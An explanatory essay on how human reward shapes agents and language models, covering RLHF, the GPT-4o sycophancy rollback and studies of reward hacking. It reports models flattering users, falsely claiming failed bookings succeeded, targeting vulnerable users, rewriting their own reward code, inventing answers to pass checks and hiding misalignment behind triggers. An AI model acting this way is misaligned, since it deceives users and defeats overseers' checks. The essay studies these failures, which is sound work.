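Making the agent myopic is the simplest way to prevent circling, and it is close to treating reward as comment. Ho and colleagues point out that when the discount factor γ is low enough, the value of an action is just the feedback it receives, so a reward-maximiser chooses the same actions as a learner that reads feedback as comment. The two can still generalise differently. A learner that considers whole policies can use feedback in one place to work out what the teacher wants in another, while a myopic agent can generalise only through the similarities its reward model captures.

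Neither remedy fully solves the problem of state training. Suppose Fido's owner gives +0.5 for every step that lands on the path. Halfway up, going on and turning back look equally good to a myopic dog, and equally correct to a dog that reads praise as comment. Either dog needs her to start punishing or ignoring the backward steps. A far-sighted dog in a continuing task can choose correctly even if she doesn't, as long as entering the house earns more than an ordinary step. He will also keep taking the early steps if she later rewards him only at the door.

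The continuing task requires an agent that can plan well across the whole problem, which is realistic for nine tiles or 30 cells but not for most tasks people care about. Knox and Stone therefore recommend myopic agents for practical applications, even though the trainer has to judge more of the individual steps. For research, they recommend far-sighted agents in continuing tasks, because an agent that learns the goal might find a better route than the one its trainer had in mind.

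## What happens when people's approval rewards a language model?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn from human reward, but the people who judge their answers don't run the training. A rater typically reads two answers and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The reward model scores far more answers than people do, so an answer that wins approval without deserving it can earn reward many times.

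### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to Atari games and simulated robots. Their program shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and she picks the better one or calls it a tie. The reward model learns from her choices by adding up the predicted rewards over each clip and applying the formula that *Pref-GUIDE* later used. Meanwhile, the agent practises to earn the predicted reward, and the program takes new clips from the agent's latest behaviour.

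Christiano and colleagues also assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time. If the reward model gives one clip a total of 3 and the other a total of 1, the formula alone gives an 88% chance that the rater prefers the first, and allowing for random answers lowers this to 84%. The chance never goes above 95%, however far apart the totals are, so a single careless answer does less damage to the model.

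With a language model, the two clips become two answers to the same prompt. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, explains that a language model also serves as the reward model. If raters prefer answer *y* to answer *y′* for the prompt *x*, training adjusts the reward *r* to reduce

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

This loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal rewards, 0.13 when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2.

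The reward model saves raters a great deal of time. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, all of which a TAMER trainer would have had to watch.

### Who raises the criterion?

Skinner watched the pigeon, gave it food and decided when the pigeon had to do more to earn it. RLHF divides this work between raters, who judge outputs, and developers, who choose the prompts and decide when to collect new comparisons and when to end training. Bahrpeyma accordingly lists interactive human shaping and RLHF as separate families of methods.

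Raters can still end up shaping an agent. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent that moves at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. The raters tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on their preferences outperformed one that learned from the score with a standard algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues describe the raters as "essentially shaping the reward".

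These raters compared clips, so they didn't have to withdraw their early approval later. The judgement that getting close to another car is better than falling behind stays true after the agent learns to overtake, whereas a score of +1 for getting close becomes misleading. When newer clips show the agent overtaking, raters will prefer them to clips in which it only gets close.

The learning algorithm can have a similar effect. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) train language models with GRPO, a common algorithm that generates several answers to the same prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. Suppose five answers score 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The average is 3, so the answer that scored 4 becomes more likely. Once the model's answers average 5, that same answer becomes less likely, even though the reward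 model still gives it a 4. The standard rises as the model improves, as it did for the robots in NERO, and no rater has to become stricter.

### What developers stage

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, then trains it to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models before beginning reinforcement learning. The model therefore produces reasonable answers before it receives any reward.

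Developers also train language models in rounds. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch in May 2024, each with new training of this kind. Developers can ask raters to compare answers from the updated language model and use these comparisons to refine the reward model. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, but the number they collected per step fell by about half each time the total number of steps doubled.

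The difficulty of the problems also matters, because if a model always or never solves a problem, all its answers earn the same reward and GRPO has no differences to learn from. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, removed programming problems that a stronger model could solve at the first attempt. Selecting harder problems like this creates a curriculum. None of these procedures requires raters to apply a stricter standard in later rounds.

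### Human reward and automatic checks

Much of the reward in current training doesn't come from people. Eshuijs and colleagues list three sources: comparisons made by people, ratings from another language model, and automatic checks of mathematical answers and computer code. OpenAI combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it.

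Rewards from people and rewards from automatic tests can go wrong in different ways. A person may prefer an answer because it flatters her, but flattery has no effect on a program that tests code. The program will, however, accept code that passes the tests by a trick, even if a programmer would reject it at a glance. We therefore can't use evidence about cheating on automatic checks to estimate how often models learn to mislead people, or vice versa.

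### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it placed its hand between the camera and the object so it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved because they couldn't judge depth from the picture. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

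Fido's owner could see exactly what he was doing, and her rewards caused a problem only when they added up around a loop. The robot's evaluators misjudged what they saw in a single clip. Closer attention might not have helped, because the picture didn't show what they needed to know. The robot didn't need any idea of deceiving them, since putting its hand in front of the object looked like a successful grasp and was presumably easier.

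The reward model can also introduce errors of its own. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. On the game *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. DeepMind (2017) explains that the reward model had to extrapolate to situations without feedback and could overestimate their reward. The result resembles a positive reward cycle, but it came from errors in the reward model's predictions, since a program that knew the true score had supplied the comparisons. New comparisons during training would have corrected the predicted reward for these volleys.

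### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among several other changes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers, which probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

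For example, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while an extra signal from users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of the main signal | Weight of users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

With these numbers, the flattering answer scores higher overall once the main signal's weight falls below two thirds, even if each signal's scores for the two answers stay the same.

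OpenAI's usual tests didn't stop the release. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage and side-by-side preferences. The trial therefore partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well.

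This is the best-documented case here of real users' approval affecting a widely used model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says each of the changes may have contributed, including the use of newer data and of the model's memory of past conversations. It didn't publish a comparison with the same update without the ratings.

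In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help when an answer pleases a user today and disappoints her next month, but it would help less if she never finds out that the advice was bad.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme form of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained a language model only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then used the new version for the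 next round.

They wrote 28 kinds of conversation in four groups and generated about 128,000 different openings for them. In the first experiments, every simulated user could be won over by a harmful answer:

| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | An apparently successful booking | Claim success after an error, or talk the user out of booking |
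| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In the booking conversations, the user couldn't see the error message, which was the same flaw as with the robot's camera.

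Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users approve of harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users approved of it, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating the others properly.

Suppose 98% of users approve only of good advice and the other 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice wins approval from 98% of users. To reach 100%, it has to tell the two groups apart and give each the answers it approves of. The improvement from 98% to 100% would be easy to overlook in an average, and most conversations would look fine to anyone who checked a few.

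In the main version of this experiment, the model received a description of each user, and the descriptions of vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Real conversations may not contain such clear signs. The researchers say the result holds even when the model is not told that these users are gullible, but the model still needs some cue to tell the groups apart. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

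No real users took part, partly for ethical reasons, so the experiment can't show how many people would reward harmful answers or how quickly a commercial chatbot would learn to give them. Williams and colleagues cite evidence from real people in a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found that RLHF can lead a model to convince human raters that wrong answers to factual and programming questions are right.

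### When a filter shapes the behaviour

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. In one attempt, they made ordinary safety examples up to 75% of the training data. This reduced harmful answers in the therapy setting only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Those tests were already a poor guide, since even the most harmful models often scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity as before training.

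In another attempt, a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

After the filter stopped obvious lies from being rewarded, the model moved to a behaviour that still won approval but was harder to detect. Skinner's busy mother shaped her child's whining in much the same way. Such a filter sets a criterion for reward, and if it excludes only the worst behaviour that developers can recognise, training may select behaviour that only just passes.

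### Why some models resisted

Eshuijs and colleagues adapted three of these settings to see which models are most at risk. They trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful or one-sided answers, and the researchers measured how much worse each model's answers to those users were than its answers to the others.

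Larger models tended to do less harm in the therapy setting but more in the advice and politics settings. The correlation between size and harm was −0.84 for therapy, +0.81 for advice and +0.72 for politics, where −1 means that every larger model did less harm and +1 means that every larger model did more.

Part of the difference came from the instructions. When the researchers told the model in the advice setting that it was a therapist, larger models no longer did more harm than smaller ones. When the researchers also described the vulnerable users explicitly and gave both groups the same writing style, the results came close to those of the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to a clear reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting that a user wants to hear "yes".

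Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training did as much harm in the therapy setting as the smallest chatbots, so size alone didn't prevent the harm. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that safety training makes harmful answers so rare that reinforcement learning has few of them to strengthen.

How much a model learns from rare harmful answers therefore depends on how the program chooses its training examples. In each round, Williams and colleagues took 160 conversations and trained on the ten best and the ten worst. Suppose one answer in a hundred is harmful and the simulated users like these answers most. A round will contain 1.6 harmful answers on average, so they will make up about 16% of the good examples, sixteen times their normal share. Eshuijs and colleagues compared only five answers to the same prompt. At the same rate of harmful answers, all five are safe 95%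 of the time, and the model then learns only which safe answer is better.

A safe answer could also earn a high reward. In the therapy and advice settings, the simulated users gave higher ratings when the model asked them questions, which a model can do without encouraging anything harmful. But the users were again language models, and a second language model often disagreed with their ratings. Results from models with up to 14 billion parameters also may not hold for the largest ones.

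### Can staged reward extend a bad habit?

In shaping, each rewarded step makes the next one more likely. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether small forms of cheating can lead to worse ones in the same way. They trained language models in a series of environments with increasing opportunities to game the reward, beginning with easily discovered tactics such as sycophancy. They then tested the models in a new environment where a model could rewrite the code that calculated its own reward.

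Some models did so, although their training had never rewarded it. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, this happened less than 1% of the time. Further training on environments without gaming didn't eliminate it, nor did training the models to be harmless.

The experiment used a curriculum, and it shows that a habit can spread past the last step that earned reward. It doesn't show that people's approval leads to tampering. Showing that the order of the environments matters would require comparing these models with others trained in the same environments in a random order.

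A tampering rate below 1% matters more if the model is still being trained than if it is only being tested. When tampering earns a high reward, reinforcement learning can strengthen the behaviour even from one success in a thousand. But the researchers built the series of environments for this purpose, and the review warns that such conditions may not arise naturally.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later found a similar spread without a graded series. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in programming environments that the company actually used. Models that learned to cheat on the tests then behaved badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The set-up was still partly artificial because the researchers first gave the models information about how to cheat.

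Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this result with four openly available models. In one version, they gave the models instructions that described three ways to cheat, and asked them not to use these. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most training settings. In another version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as fake news articles and blog posts, that described the cheats. Two of the four models then learned to cheat.

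The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The two models that learned to cheat from the documents, each trained twice, gave misaligned answers between 5.7% and 12.8% of the time overall. Most of the increase came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate ranged from 15% to 65%. One of these models had also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour in a comparison run where cheating was impossible. In a version that combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model learned to cheat but became significantly less misaligned.

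The documents account for some of the misalignment, since two of the four models gave more misaligned answers after reading them, before any reinforcement learning. The results support the claim that models readily learn to cheat on faulty checks, but they give weaker support to the claim that cheating makes models behave worse in general.

### Cheating after ordinary training

Models can also game their instructions when their training wasn't designed to teach cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this in eight artificial settings. In one, a model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. The model could report the problem, or it could pass the automatic check by inventing an answer in the right format. In another, a customer service model could leave out the link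 for rating its performance when the customer was angry.

The researchers compared four pairs of models. The second model in each pair was the first model after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Much of the reward came from automatic checks, and some of the models also learned from reward models. In every pair, the second model gamed its instructions more often than the first, with increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on the programming tasks and 43% on the others. Programming tasks were common in the models' training, which may explain the difference.

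Some of the increase may come from greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat. In the more complicated settings, the earlier models often did not get far enough for cheating to be possible.

### Countermeasures

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two ways to reduce cheating without new training. They let a model give up on a task it couldn't complete, and they told it explicitly not to exploit the flaw. Each reduced cheating substantially but didn't end it.

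Developers can also change the training by repairing a faulty test when they notice a model exploiting it, or by giving the judges more detailed rules. Like the white lines in front of the robot's camera, each repair helps only with a trick that somebody has already discovered.

Anthropic's researchers reported success with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions ask for the unwanted behaviour. A model that has permission to cheat still earns reward for cheating, but it is also following its instructions. The researchers hope it won't carry the behaviour into situations where nobody has asked for it. This is similar to Ho and colleagues' distinction between reward as an incentive and reward as a comment, because changing the context of a reward can change what is learned from it.

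The model may learn to behave badly only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. The therapy model that targeted 2% of its users had such a trigger, and a test on only the other 98% would have missed the bad behavior.
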